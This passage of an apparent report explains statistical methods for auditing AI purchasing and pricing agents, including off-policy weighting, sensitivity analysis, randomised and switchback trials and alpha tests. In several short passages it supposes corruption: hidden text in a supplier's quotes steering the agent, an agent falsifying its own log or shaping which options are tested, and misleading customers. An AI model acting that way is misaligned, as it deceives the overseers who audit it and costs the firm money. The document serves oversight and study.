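A human buyer's propensities usually have to be guessed, but an AI agent's can be measured because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that these probabilities can be exact if the choice is a single token, such as the letter A or B. For longer answers, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) uses a fixed list of possible actions and divides the probability of each action's full text by the total for the list. If the list contains only "order from A", with a probability of 0.00006, and "order from B", with 0.00002, the resulting propensities are 75% and 25%.

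Those percentages can differ from the propensities. If the firm sets the model to always pick the most likely token, the agent may choose A every time, with a true propensity of 1. The propensity is harder to estimate when the agent writes out its reasoning first. By the time it names a supplier, its reasoning has usually determined the choice, so the final token may have a probability near 1. The propensity is the average of that supplier's probability over all the reasoning the agent might have written.

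The firm can estimate that average by running the agent repeatedly on the saved input and counting its choices. This works well for common choices but badly for rare ones. If B's true propensity is 0.02, the agent will choose B about four times in 200 runs, and the standard error will be about half the true propensity. An estimate that is half the true propensity doubles the weight. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true propensity takes about 4,900 runs for a single case. The firm also needs the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then. It's much better to record the propensity when the agent decides.

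Even exact probabilities are of little use for long text, such as a negotiating email. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) explains that a response's probability is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between two models accumulate until nearly all the weights are close to zero. The probabilities are also often unavailable for commercial models. The paper's method converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then weights the old responses so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new model's responses. It uses these weights to correct the scores that an automatic judge gives the new responses. In the paper's tests, the method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives.

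Xiang and colleagues' method assumes that texts with similar meanings should get similar corrections. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that representations of meaning can place two texts close together when they differ only by a negation. The method could therefore give almost the same correction to an email that accepts a penalty clause and one that refuses it.

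### When the choice never varies

If the agent always buys from A, no weighting scheme can be used to estimate what B would have cost. Pricing has the same problem. Elmachtoub, Gupta and Zhao (2023), in *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Pricing*, note that when a firm sets prices by a fixed rule, even raising every price by 2% leaves no overlap between the old and new pricing rules.

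Prices have an order, so a firm may reasonably assume that demand at £10.20 resembles demand at £10. Elmachtoub and colleagues choose weights that minimise the worst error over all revenue curves of a given smoothness. Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich (2026), in *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead start from an experiment with random prices and share information between neighbouring ones. This substantially reduced the variance in their simulated travel-insurance market, and an insurer could use one experiment to evaluate any number of pricing rules. Suppliers have no such order, so a firm that knows what A and B cost can infer little about C.

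Some fixed rules leave usable comparisons. If the agent scores each quote and always takes the highest, orders where A barely won should resemble those where B barely won. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) develops an estimator for logs produced by partly or entirely deterministic rules and applies it to coupon targeting on a major online platform.

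The lack of variation causes the most trouble when someone corrupts the agent in a few chosen cases. Suppose hidden text in A's quotations makes the agent choose A whenever A bids for a large order. The log then has no large orders that A bid for but another supplier won, so the firm can't estimate what A's rivals would have cost on those orders. A propensity that jumps to 1 for one kind of order is worth investigating, though A may just be clearly the best supplier for it.

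### What the log leaves out

Some logs omit entire cases. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (Huang and Wang, 2026) uses sales records from the clothing chain H&M that have no entry for a product on days when nobody bought it. If an item sells one unit a day on average and customers arrive independently, the days that appear in such a log average about 1.6 sales. Huang and Wang corrected for this by fitting their model to the probability of each sales figure given that at least one sale occurred. Their model, a form of the direct method, uses a language model to play 50 types of customer and estimate how likely each is to buy at a given price. It predicted sales better than the other models they tested. A purchasing log can have a similar gap if it omits orders that the agent cancelled after seeing the quotes.

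Other logs omit facts that influenced the choice. In the earlier example, if nobody records which orders were urgent, the weights can't correct for urgency. An AI agent has an advantage over a human buyer because the firm can save everything the agent read. If the agent chooses at random given that input, and the log holds both the input and the propensity, nothing outside the log can have affected both the choice and the cost. The advantage disappears if the agent looks up live information that nobody saves, or if employees override some of its choices without recording why.

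### Sensitivity analysis

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) points out that the records can't determine the new policy's value at all if a hidden factor's influence could be any size. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on that influence and calculates the range of values still possible.

A common version is the marginal sensitivity model, which Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, credit to Tan (2006). It uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The analyst chooses a number Γ of at least 1 and assumes that someone who knew the hidden factor would multiply or divide the odds of the choice by no more than Γ. If the propensity without the hidden factor is p, then, by the formula in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation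 when Causality is Uncertain* (2022), the ratio of p to the true propensity lies between:

p + (1 − p)/Γ and Γ + p × (1 − Γ)

In the example, p is 0.1 for B. If Γ is 2, the ratio lies between 0.55 and 1.9, so B's true propensity on a given order is between 5.3% and 18.2%, and its weight is between 5.5 and 19. To find the highest possible cost, the analyst gives the weight of 19 to the most expensive third of B's purchases and 5.5 to the rest, which keeps the average weight at 10. If costs follow a bell curve, "always B" could cost as much as 109.8. Giving the weight of 19 to the cheapest third instead produces the lowest possible cost, 90.2. The agent's actual average was 103.6, so the firm can't tell whether B would have been cheaper, even before allowing for sampling error.

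A Γ of about 1.3 is enough to overturn the finding, because the upper limit then reaches 103.6. A small amount of confounding could therefore explain B's whole apparent advantage, such as a hidden factor that moved B's chance of selection between about 8% and 13%. If urgency had been missing from the earlier example, Γ would have had to be about 9.5 to allow for it.

Γ is hard to choose. According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers choose it based on how much confounding they believe there is, though they can use limits from a separate method as a reference where those exist. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting the estimate if the range is narrow and collecting more data if it is wide. But a narrow range is reassuring only if Γ was large enough, and a manager who wants the agent cleared has an incentive to choose a small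 Γ.

### Decisions that change the market

All these estimators assume that one decision doesn't affect the result of another. Bottou and colleagues call this the isolation assumption and stress that it is only approximately true. An advertising system can raise revenue today by showing more adverts, then lose revenue later when users and advertisers grow impatient. They suggest also measuring signs of that damage, such as how relevant human judges find the adverts.

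In the purchasing example, B supplied about 100 orders, but "always B" would give it 1,000. B might then run out of capacity or offer a volume discount, and A might cut its prices to win the business back. The records therefore show roughly what one more order from B would have cost, but not what giving B every order would have cost.

A decision can also affect later results. *AIGP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pricing system built for Tao Factory, part of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The researchers found that a price set today changes a product's exposure, traffic and sales over several days, because it affects the product's place in search results and recommendations. One response is to judge whole weeks instead of single decisions, but at five purchases a week, 1,000 purchases then give only 200 observations.

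### Who writes the log

The estimates depend on the log being accurate, which is risky to assume when the agent under review helped write it. An agent that favours A might leave out a low quote from B, or describe A's expensive orders as urgent to make them look justified. These entries could also be honest mistakes, but the estimates would be wrong either way.

Comparing the propensities with the number of times the agent made each choice will reveal some errors. If the log gives B a propensity of 0.2, B should get about 200 of 1,000 orders. If it got only 100, the propensities are almost certainly wrong. The comparison could miss a smaller error. If the log gave B a propensity of 0.12, the expected number would be 120, and a shortfall of 20 is just within what chance allows. Counting also won't reveal a missing quote or a false description of an order.

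The firm can keep most of this record without relying on the agent. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) lists the circumstances, the choice, the outcome and the propensity as what the record needs. Separate software can save the full input, the available options and the model version, and the accounts department can supply the final cost. The agent can give each supplier a probability, and a separate program can then draw the supplier at random, so the firm knows the propensity exactly, whatever the agent writes afterwards. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which replays language agents from saved points, adds that the saved state must reproduce the agent's environment exactly, and that any model that predicts results must be fixed before the results that will test it are collected.

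### Choosing propensities in advance

A firm that chooses suppliers at random must decide how often to pick each one. In the example, if B had turned out 4 more expensive than A, giving B a tenth of the orders would have cost an extra 400 on a budget of 100,000. That is a modest price for being able to check the agent later, and the firm is in effect running a small trial all the time.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculated which propensities give plain weighting the smallest error. They consider outcomes that are either success or failure. When the firm knows which policy it will evaluate and roughly how often each option succeeds, the best propensity for an option is proportional to:

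(new policy's probability of choosing it) × √(its success rate)

Suppose one option succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%. If the new policy would pick the better option nine times in ten, the firm should pick it 96% of the time while collecting data. If the new policy would pick it only one time in ten, the firm should pick it 25% of the time. In both cases the records give a more precise estimate than running the new policy would, and the firm succeeds more often while collecting them. If a policy always makes the same choice, however, the best way to evaluate it is to run it.

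Firms often have several candidate policies in mind. For each option, the firm can replace the new policy's probability in the formula with the square root of the average squared probability across the candidates. If the candidates are "always A" and "always B", and the two suppliers perform similarly, the formula gives an equal split between A and B. In the purchasing example, an equal split would cut the standard error of the difference between A and B from 2.1 to 1.3 and raise the chance of detecting that difference from 47% to 89%.

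A firm that knows nothing about the options or the policies should pick uniformly at random, which minimises the worst possible error. Uniform picking is wasteful when there are many options. In one simulation with 10,000 items to recommend, 1,000 records concentrated on the ten most promising items were as informative as 100,000 records from uniform picking.

Leaving some options out of the data collection can make the estimate more accurate. Douglas and colleagues simulated 100,000 options and 1,000 records, with the policy being evaluated using only the best 200 options. Collecting data on about 180 promising options gave an average squared error about one fiftieth of that from the best version of softmax, a common rule that gives every option some chance. But the bias from options never tried doesn't shrink as records accumulate. In an audit, someone also has to predict which options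 are promising. If the agent under review makes those predictions, it may rule out the suppliers whose prices would have shown it was overpaying.

These results come from theory and simulation, and the formula works less well when the predicted success rates are inaccurate. Douglas and colleagues recommend moving uncertain predictions towards the average, which in their simulations could restore an advantage over running the new policy directly.

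### Tests on real prices and bids

Bottou and colleagues ran the most convincing test on real data, using Microsoft's search engine Bing. They randomly varied the threshold that decides which adverts appear prominently and which go to the sidebar, usually multiplying it by between about 0.5 and 1.7. They used 22 million pages of search results, collected over five weeks, to estimate what would have happened with different thresholds. They also showed a separate group of pages during the same period with thresholds about 18% lower, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent adverts and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The estimates became much less certain for thresholds outside the range they had tried. Few firms have 22 million comparable decisions, and the test didn't cover how advertisers would react in the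 long run.

The test closest to procurement concerns automated bidding. Guha and Pathak (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments*, had results from live tests comparing payment rule X with Y and X with Z. They used these records to predict how Y would do against Z, then checked the prediction against a live test of those two. The prediction got the direction of the differences right. They had to approximate the rules with models fitted to the data. Treating payments as continuous, instead of grouping them into bands as simpler methods do, cut the average percentage error by about 20%. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and knowing the direction isn't enough to tell how much an agent lost.

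Other studies use real prices but have no live result to compare against. Elmachtoub and colleagues took interest rates and customer decisions from a North American car lender and used samples of only 50 loans to estimate the revenue from rates 5% or 10% higher or lower. For a 5% increase in one group of loans, their method had an average squared error of 0.11, against 0.17 for ordinary regression and 0.80 for a doubly robust method that assumed demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. In another group, the straight-line method did better for a 5% cut. They also calculated a lower bound that the true revenue should exceed 90% of the time. For the first increase, this bound was about half the true revenue, which is safe but not very informative.

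The "true" revenue in that study came from a model fitted to the lender's data, since nobody knows what customers would have done at other rates. The test therefore shows how closely each method matches the model's revenue estimates. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) also relied on an estimated demand model, because its researchers couldn't test their prices on live customers.

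*Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a simpler check, which averages the results of past cases where the old price happened to be close to the new rule's price. This is easy to explain to managers, but because the cases aren't weighted, it gives too much importance to situations in which the old and new rules already set similar prices.

Ma and colleagues trained a model on more than 5 million past pricing steps to estimate the long-term value of each price change, then used it to train a language model that sets prices. In a 14-day live test, the system raised the value of goods sold by 13.21% compared with the existing one. That is good evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show that the value estimates were accurate. The training data is also a concern, because 60% of it came from the products with the highest sales in their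 group. Some of those products will have sold well by luck, and the model may have learned to imitate whatever prices they had.

### Agents that take many steps

A purchase may involve dozens of steps, such as searching for suppliers, reading quotes and negotiating. The weight for the whole sequence is the product of the ratios at each step. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded steps, the weight is about a million. Liu and colleagues found that these weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude for language agents on four sets of tasks.

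One alternative is a world model, a simulator trained on the old agent's records. The new agent takes a step in the simulator, which generates what the agent would see next, and this repeats until the task ends. A separate part predicts the reward, and the estimate is the average predicted reward over many simulated runs. The simulator generates each observation as a whole rather than word by word, as earlier text simulators did, so an early mistake can't spoil the rest of that observation. It also adjusts what it generates to suit the new agent's behaviour.

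Liu and colleagues tested this on text-based question answering, science exercises, household tasks and online shopping. They made weaker versions of each agent by replacing between a quarter and all of its actions with random ones. They compared the estimated ranking of the versions with the real one, using a rank correlation in which 1 means a perfect match. The world model averaged 0.82 over six settings, with a lowest score of 0.67. Plain weighting averaged −0.61 and the doubly robust estimator −0.15. Self-normalised weighting averaged 0.48, but some of its high scores resulted only from how computers round very small numbers.

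Most of these correlations rest on only five versions of an agent, and the 95% interval for one of the household settings runs from −0.91 to 1.00. The method also requires access to the new agent's internal calculations, which commercial providers don't usually allow. The scores measure ranking, not the size of the differences between agents, and ranking an agent above a copy that acts at random half the time is much easier than detecting that an agent overpays by 2%.

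## Randomised trials inside firms

A firm's records can show what another supplier would have cost only if the agent sometimes chose that supplier. In a randomised trial, the firm creates this variation by letting chance decide which orders, weeks or regions the agent handles. Urgency, order size and every other confounder then balance out on average, even if nobody recorded them. Results still depend partly on luck, and in business data this noise is often large enough to hide the agent's effect.

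### Sending some orders to a reference decider

A reference decider is the person or program that the firm compares with the agent, such as a human buyer, last year's software or a fixed rule like "take the lowest approved quote". As each order arrives, separate software randomly assigns it to the agent or the reference decider before either receives the quotes. The firm later compares the average cost of the two groups of orders.

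Human buyers may hand awkward orders back to the agent. If the firm then counts those orders as the agent's, it brings back the confounding that randomisation was meant to remove. The usual solution, intention-to-treat analysis, counts each order in the group it was randomly assigned to, whoever handled it. This makes the gap between the agent and the buyers look smaller. If the buyers hand back a fifth of their orders, a true gap of 2% shows up as about 1.6%.

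Splitting orders evenly between the AI and the human buyer needs the fewest orders. With 20% noise, detecting a 2% gap takes 3,136 orders in all, as calculated earlier. A firm that gives the human buyer only one order in ten needs about 8,700, because the smaller group's average is more uncertain. At five orders a week, the trial would take 33 years instead of 12.

The main threat to this design is spillover, where decisions in one group affect results in the other. If the agent negotiates a discount that a supplier then gives to the whole firm, the human buyer's costs fall too, and the trial understates the saving. In pricing, spillover can exaggerate the benefit. If the agent cuts the price of a blue shirt and sells ten more, all to customers who would otherwise have bought a similar shirt from the comparison group, one group gains ten sales and the other loses ten. The trial shows a gap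 of 20 shirts, although the firm's total sales haven't changed. Putting close substitutes in the same group reduces the problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

### Alternating policies over time

Some decisions can't be split up in this way. If a ride-hailing company changes its fares for half the passengers in a city, drivers move in response, which changes waiting times for the other half. A switchback trial instead applies one policy at a time to the whole system and randomly chooses the policy for each block of time.

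Carry-over, where an earlier policy affects later results, can bias trials that switch between policies over time. Suppose an agent's discounts raise a shop's sales by 10 units today but cut tomorrow's by 6, because customers have stocked up. The true gain is 4 units a day. If the shop tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to offer the discounts, yesterday's policy is equally likely to have been either one, so its effect cancels out and the trial shows a gain of 10. If the shop tosses the coin once a week, only the first day of each week can follow a different policy, and the estimate falls to about 4.9. Leaving out that day gives the correct answer of 4, but weekly tosses give the shop only 52 weeks a year to compare. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats the central trade-off in such trials as one between frequent switching, which keeps the two policies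 balanced over time, and long blocks, which let earlier effects fade.

*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) provides tests for carry-over and for anticipation, where a future assignment affects current results. For example, staff who know the agent takes over on Monday might rush difficult orders through on Friday. The carry-over test gives only a lower limit on how long the effect lasts, so a firm that finds two days of carry-over can't conclude that it stops after two.

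A firm with many sites can switch each site's policy at different times, which gives it more comparisons. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) found that such a design had the lowest standard error of those it compared on e-commerce data, while still allowing for carry-over. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) rebalances the groups in every period using the results so far. To handle carry-over, it compares regions that have kept the same policy since the previous period. This works if the effect lasts one period, but less well if it lasts longer, such as when a discount affects sales for a month.

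### Assigning whole regions

If the agent runs purchasing in some regions for the whole trial and a human runs it in the rest, no region switches policy, so there is no carry-over. The usual difficulty is having too few regions. Six regions, with three for each policy, allow only 20 possible assignments. Even the widest possible margin between the two groups would arise by chance in 2 of those 20, counting both directions. A test based on these assignments therefore has a minimum p-value of 10% and cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. Eight regions, with four for each policy, allow 70 assignments, which lowers the minimum to about 3%.

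Orders in the same region share local luck, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent orders would. With the correlation of 0.01 from the earlier example, 500 orders from one region carry about as much information as 83 independent ones.

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, describe a very large regional trial in which researchers at eBay varied spending on search adverts worth tens of millions of dollars. They estimated that the adverts caused 0.44% of total sales, with a 95% interval from −0.77% to 1.66%. The central estimate implied a 68% loss on the adverts, but the top of the interval implied a 16% profit.

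### Twenty-five trials of advertising

Randomising individuals gives far more units than randomising regions. Lewis and Rao studied 25 advertising trials that randomised individuals. Large American retailers and financial firms ran them on Yahoo, mostly between 2007 and 2011, and spent $2.8 million in total. The median campaign lasted two weeks and reached over a million people. The retailers could link each person's exposure to adverts to their purchases online and in shops. These are very good conditions for a business trial, yet the median 95% interval for the return on the money spent was more than 100 percentage points wide.

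The reason is that purchases vary widely from person to person. The standard deviation of spending per person was typically about ten times the mean, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. In Lewis and Rao's example of a typical retail campaign, the adverts cost $0.14 per person and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign must bring in $0.175 of gross profit per person, or $0.35 of extra sales. That is 5% of mean sales of $7, a large increase for one campaign but small compared with the standard deviation of $75.

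The t-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. With N people in each group, its expected value is:

t = √(N/2) × (effect / standard deviation)

With 2 million people, N is 1 million and the expected t is √500,000 × (0.35/75) = 3.30. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the campaign's effect about 95% of the time. With 200,000 people, the expected t is 1.04, and the test would miss the effect nearly three-quarters of the time.

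When a trial this small produces a significant result, the estimate is too high. The standard error is about $0.34, so only an estimate above about $0.55 counts as significant, and $0.55 is already more than 50% above the true effect. A manager who hears only about the significant results will overestimate how well things work.

Detecting an effect on sales is easier than detecting a profit. The campaign breaks even at $0.28 of extra sales per person, so telling a 25% return from a zero return means detecting a difference of $0.07 per person. With 2 million people, the expected t-statistic for that difference is 0.66. Lewis and Rao aim for 3, which would take about 41 million people.

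Only 10 of the 25 trials could reliably detect whether the adverts had any effect. Three could distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the median campaign would have needed to be nine times larger to do so. None could reliably distinguish a 10% return from breaking even; the median retail trial would have needed 61 times as many people to do so, and the median financial trial 1,241 times as many. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao estimate that an informative trial needs easily more than 10 million person-weeks.

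They caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. Advertising is also unusually hard to measure, because each advert is cheap and can pay for itself by changing a few people's behaviour. In the purchasing example, the bias is a tenth of the noise, while the effect of a typical campaign is less than a two-hundredth of the noise. One purchase therefore carries about 460 times as much information as one person in the advertising trial. But the advertiser can reach a million people in a fortnight, while the purchasing agent makes 260 purchases a year. A World Bank blog post suggests that firms find it as hard, or harder, to judge other changes to how they work, which may help explain why many don't adopt good management practices.

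### Why estimates without a trial did worse

Lewis and Rao argue that a firm facing such wide intervals would make matters worse by going back to its ordinary records, even though these contain much more data. In their typical campaign, the adverts explain about 0.0005% of the variation in sales, so an analyst who leaves out a factor that explains even 0.01% can get a badly wrong answer. A larger sample narrows the interval around that answer without correcting the error.

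Targeting makes such factors almost certain. Suppose an advert costs half a cent and each sale it causes earns $30. It breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people targeted were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than everyone else, simply comparing the two groups gives a difference 600 times the effect of a break-even advert.

*How measurable is online advertising?* (Gordon and three colleagues, 2019) compares the usual methods of estimating the effect of adverts with the results of 15 randomised trials at Facebook, which had 500 million observations. The usual methods mostly overstated the effect, but in some cases they significantly understated it.

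Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 trials and much better data. They set aside each trial's control group and, among the people the campaign could have reached, compared those who had seen the advert with those who had not. They tried to adjust for differences between the two groups using more than 5,000 facts about each user. Propensity score matching compares people who were about equally likely to see the advert. Double machine learning predicts both exposure and purchases, then measures the link between the errors in the two predictions. The table gives the median lift, the percentage increase that the advert caused or appeared to cause.

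| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overstated the median effect on purchases almost fivefold. Gordon and colleagues attribute this error more to the data than to the models. An auction determines who sees each advert, and Facebook doesn't keep the details of every auction, so the analyst can't reconstruct why one person saw the advert and another didn't.

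The Facebook results are strong evidence against adjusting for whatever happens to be in a database. They are weaker evidence against weighting past records, provided the firm has saved the agent's full input and the probability of each choice, which Facebook's records lacked. A firm that only compares the agent's orders with a human buyer's, adjusting for size and urgency, has much the same problem as the analysts at Facebook.

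### Getting more from each trial

Information from before the trial can remove some of the noise. People who spent a lot last month tend to spend a lot this month, so the analyst compares only the spending that past purchases don't predict. Lewis and Rao removed up to 40% of the variance this way, and they cite work by Deng and colleagues that removed up to 50%. But halving the variance cuts the standard error by only 29%, the same as doubling the sample. Cutting the standard error tenfold would require a prediction that explains 99% of the variance.

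Purchasing trials can remove more of the noise than advertising trials can, because market prices explain much of what an order costs. With the benchmark from the earlier example, whose correlation with the noise is 0.9, the two-group trial needs about 600 orders instead of 3,136.

Choosing what to randomise can help just as much. Suppose the agent and a human buyer each choose a supplier for every order, without seeing the other's choice, and they agree four times in five. Orders on which they agree would cost the same either way, so an average cost gap of 2% across all orders means a gap of 10% on the orders where they disagree. If the firm picks at random between the two suppliers only when they disagree, it needs about 126 such orders, or roughly 630 orders in all. The drawback is that the human has to work on every order.

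Waiting longer can make a trial less informative if the effect fades, because each extra week adds noise but little signal. Lewis and Rao show that another week helps only if its expected effect is at least half the average of the weeks so far. If a campaign raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, including a third week helps only if the expected increase that week is at least 1.75%.

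The other remedy is a very large sample, which large online companies can get. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran trials with millions of users on a cross-border shopping platform that had added generative AI to seven parts of its business. The effects on sales ranged from undetectable to 16.3%. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, randomised 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites in a trial of Javo, a sales agent made by his own company. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, with an interval from 5.1% to 14.9%. Trials this large can detect large effects, but even this one couldn't have measured a 2% effect with any precision.

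### Trials of AI against people

At Zalando, a European online fashion shop, algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials that blocked some of these overrides at random. The first covered 32,000 products with overrides that a formula had predicted would do badly, and blocking those overrides raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products from the whole range. Blocking every override in that trial reduced revenue but had no significant effect on profit, because some overrides helped and others hurt. A firm looking only at average profit might have concluded that the overrides made no difference.

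*High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 trials of a new Zalando algorithm against partly manual discounts during sales in 2023 and 2024. The trials randomised products rather than customers, so that everyone saw the same price, and assigned them in clusters to limit spillover between similar items. The algorithm raised profit by 6.00%, with an interval from 0.79% to 11.03%, and had no significant effect on revenue. Even with 6.2 million articles, the interval is about 10 percentage points wide. Each trial lasted 4 to 10 days, too short to show whether the discounts took sales from later weeks. Profit rose by 16.7% in Germany, but picking out one strong market is likely to exaggerate the benefit, as picking out significant results does.

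Both trials tested forecasting and optimisation software, not agents built on language models. Tannenbaum compared one such agent, Javo, with people, but in selling rather than pricing. On 20 sites with staffed chat, 11.26% of visitors who talked to Javo bought or booked, against 11.20% of those who talked to a human. He had set a margin in advance, and the result showed that Javo was no more than 7% worse. Setting a margin is useful for a firm that only wants to know whether delegation is safe, because a small trial can fail to detect a real difference.

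Purchasing has large field tests but little randomisation. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that algorithms that made the final decisions on stock orders at Alibaba ran out of fewer items and held less stock than human buyers, who panicked during lockdowns. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* adds that the algorithms did best with slow-moving products and that people were still needed for items with frequent promotions. If the algorithms and the human buyers each mostly handled the products that suited them, their average results can't show which is the better buyer.

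*DeepStock* (2026) shows how much the choice of products can matter. Alibaba first tried a new ordering system on the 10% of its imported products with the most room for improvement. Stock of those products sold 9.5 days faster relative to the other products. When the company extended the system to all imported products, the gain was 1 day compared with a simulation of the old system. The two figures come from different methods and periods, but products chosen because they are doing badly also tend to improve on their own. *ORPR* (2025) compared a new model with the existing algorithm in a September 2025 test at JD.com, another Chinese retailer, where managers also chose which products the new model would handle.

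The closest randomised trial to procurement compares one AI with another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, employees were randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. Buyers with the stronger model paid $2.45 less for the same item, or about 12% of the average price of about $20. The trial could detect this difference with only 782 deals because many items sold in more than one market, which let the researchers compare prices for the same item. Agents choose which deals to close, so some of the gap may reflect better opportunities rather than better bargaining. People with the weaker model rated their deals as just as fair, so complaints from staff would not have revealed the problem.

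### Corruption that a trial can miss

A good average can hide a minority of bad decisions. An agent that saves 2% on 49 orders and overpays by 50% on the fiftieth is still about 1% cheaper than its reference decider, and would pass a trial. Comparing the groups within each category of supplier and order size may reveal this, if the firm picks the categories in advance and each contains enough orders.

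Rare large contracts are even harder to assess. Suppose one contract in 1,000 is worth £2 million and the rest are worth £10,000 each. An agent that overpays by 10% on the large one loses £200,000, about as much as if it had overpaid by 2% on all the others, but the average percentage overpaid rises by only 0.01 percentage points. If the firm measures the loss in pounds instead, the large contract counts in proportion to its value but also produces nearly all the noise. Analysts often reduce such noise by capping extreme values. Tannenbaum capped revenue at the level that only one visitor in 1,000 had exceeded before the trial, which is reasonable for estimating typical sales. A similar cap here could hide the overpayment completely. Many firms would also refuse to assign a £2 million contract at random, so the decisions with the most at stake may never enter the trial.

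A trial can't detect a fault that affects both groups equally. If someone has tampered with the list of approved suppliers, the agent and the human buyer will both overpay. An older version of the same model is a poor comparison because it may share the newer version's faults.

Tampering may also begin after the trial ends. The firm can guard against this by permanently sending a random tenth of its orders to the reference decider, but at five orders a week, a year of this would reveal only a large bias. The firm also needs to measure the agent's other effects. Tannenbaum tracked returns, complaints and unsupported product claims as well as sales, since an agent can raise revenue by misleading customers.

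## Separating luck from skill in investment returns

A firm that lets an agent invest money can often judge the agent without running a trial, by comparing its returns with the published returns of a cheap index fund over the same days. Economists have used such comparisons for decades to judge human fund managers, and researchers now apply the same methods to AI traders. These methods test for skill, but corruption can lower an agent's returns, raise them or leave them unchanged, so the tests will detect it only in some cases.

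### Factor exposures and alpha

A fund can beat the market for a year simply by holding riskier stocks, or a style of stock that happened to do well. Factor regression estimates how much of the return came from such holdings. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, fit this equation to each fund's monthly returns:

fund − cash = a + b × (market − cash) + s × SMB + h × HML + m × MOM + e

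Cash is the return on one-month US Treasury bills. SMB is the return on small companies' stocks minus the return on large companies' stocks. HML is the return on stocks that are cheap relative to the company's book value minus the return on expensive ones, and MOM is the return on recent winners minus the return on recent losers. The slopes b, s, h and m are the fund's factor exposures, and e is the month's noise. The intercept, a, estimates alpha, the part of the return that the factor exposures don't explain.

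Suppose cash pays 4% in a year, the market returns 16% and MOM is 5%. An agent returns 15%, with b at 0.9, m at 0.2 and the other slopes at zero. Its exposures account for 0.9 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 11.8 points of return above cash, but it earned only 11, so its alpha is −0.8%. A passive mix with the same exposures would have returned 15.8%. Alpha depends on which factors the analyst includes. Without momentum, and with b still at 0.9, the agent's alpha would be +0.2%.

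Before costs, the alphas of all investors must add up to zero, because together they own the whole market. Fama and French found that from 1984 to 2006, American stock-picking funds, weighted by size, had an alpha close to zero before fees and between −0.81% and −1.00% a year after fees.

### Simulating funds with no skill

An average near zero could conceal some very good managers and some very bad ones. But among thousands of funds, a few will have a high alpha by luck alone. To find out how high, Fama and French simulated a world in which no manager had any alpha:

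1. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns. This set its true alpha to zero and kept its noise.
2. They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in their data, allowing repeats, and used the same months for every fund. Funds that tended to do well or badly together therefore still did so.
3. They ran the regression again on each fund and recorded the t-statistic of its alpha.
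4. They repeated the draw 10,000 times.

The table compares the average simulated t-statistics with the real ones for 3,156 funds, using the equation without momentum.

| Percentile of funds | Simulated, zero alpha | Real, after fees | Real, before fees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

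After fees, even the 95th-percentile fund did slightly worse than its counterpart in simulations where every manager had just enough skill to cover costs and only luck separated them. Before fees, the real results spread more widely than the simulated ones in both directions, which suggests that some managers add value and others destroy it. The differences are small, since Fama and French estimate that true alphas before fees have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, so only about 2.3% of funds have a true alpha above 2.5%. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, they expect a portfolio of low-cost index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

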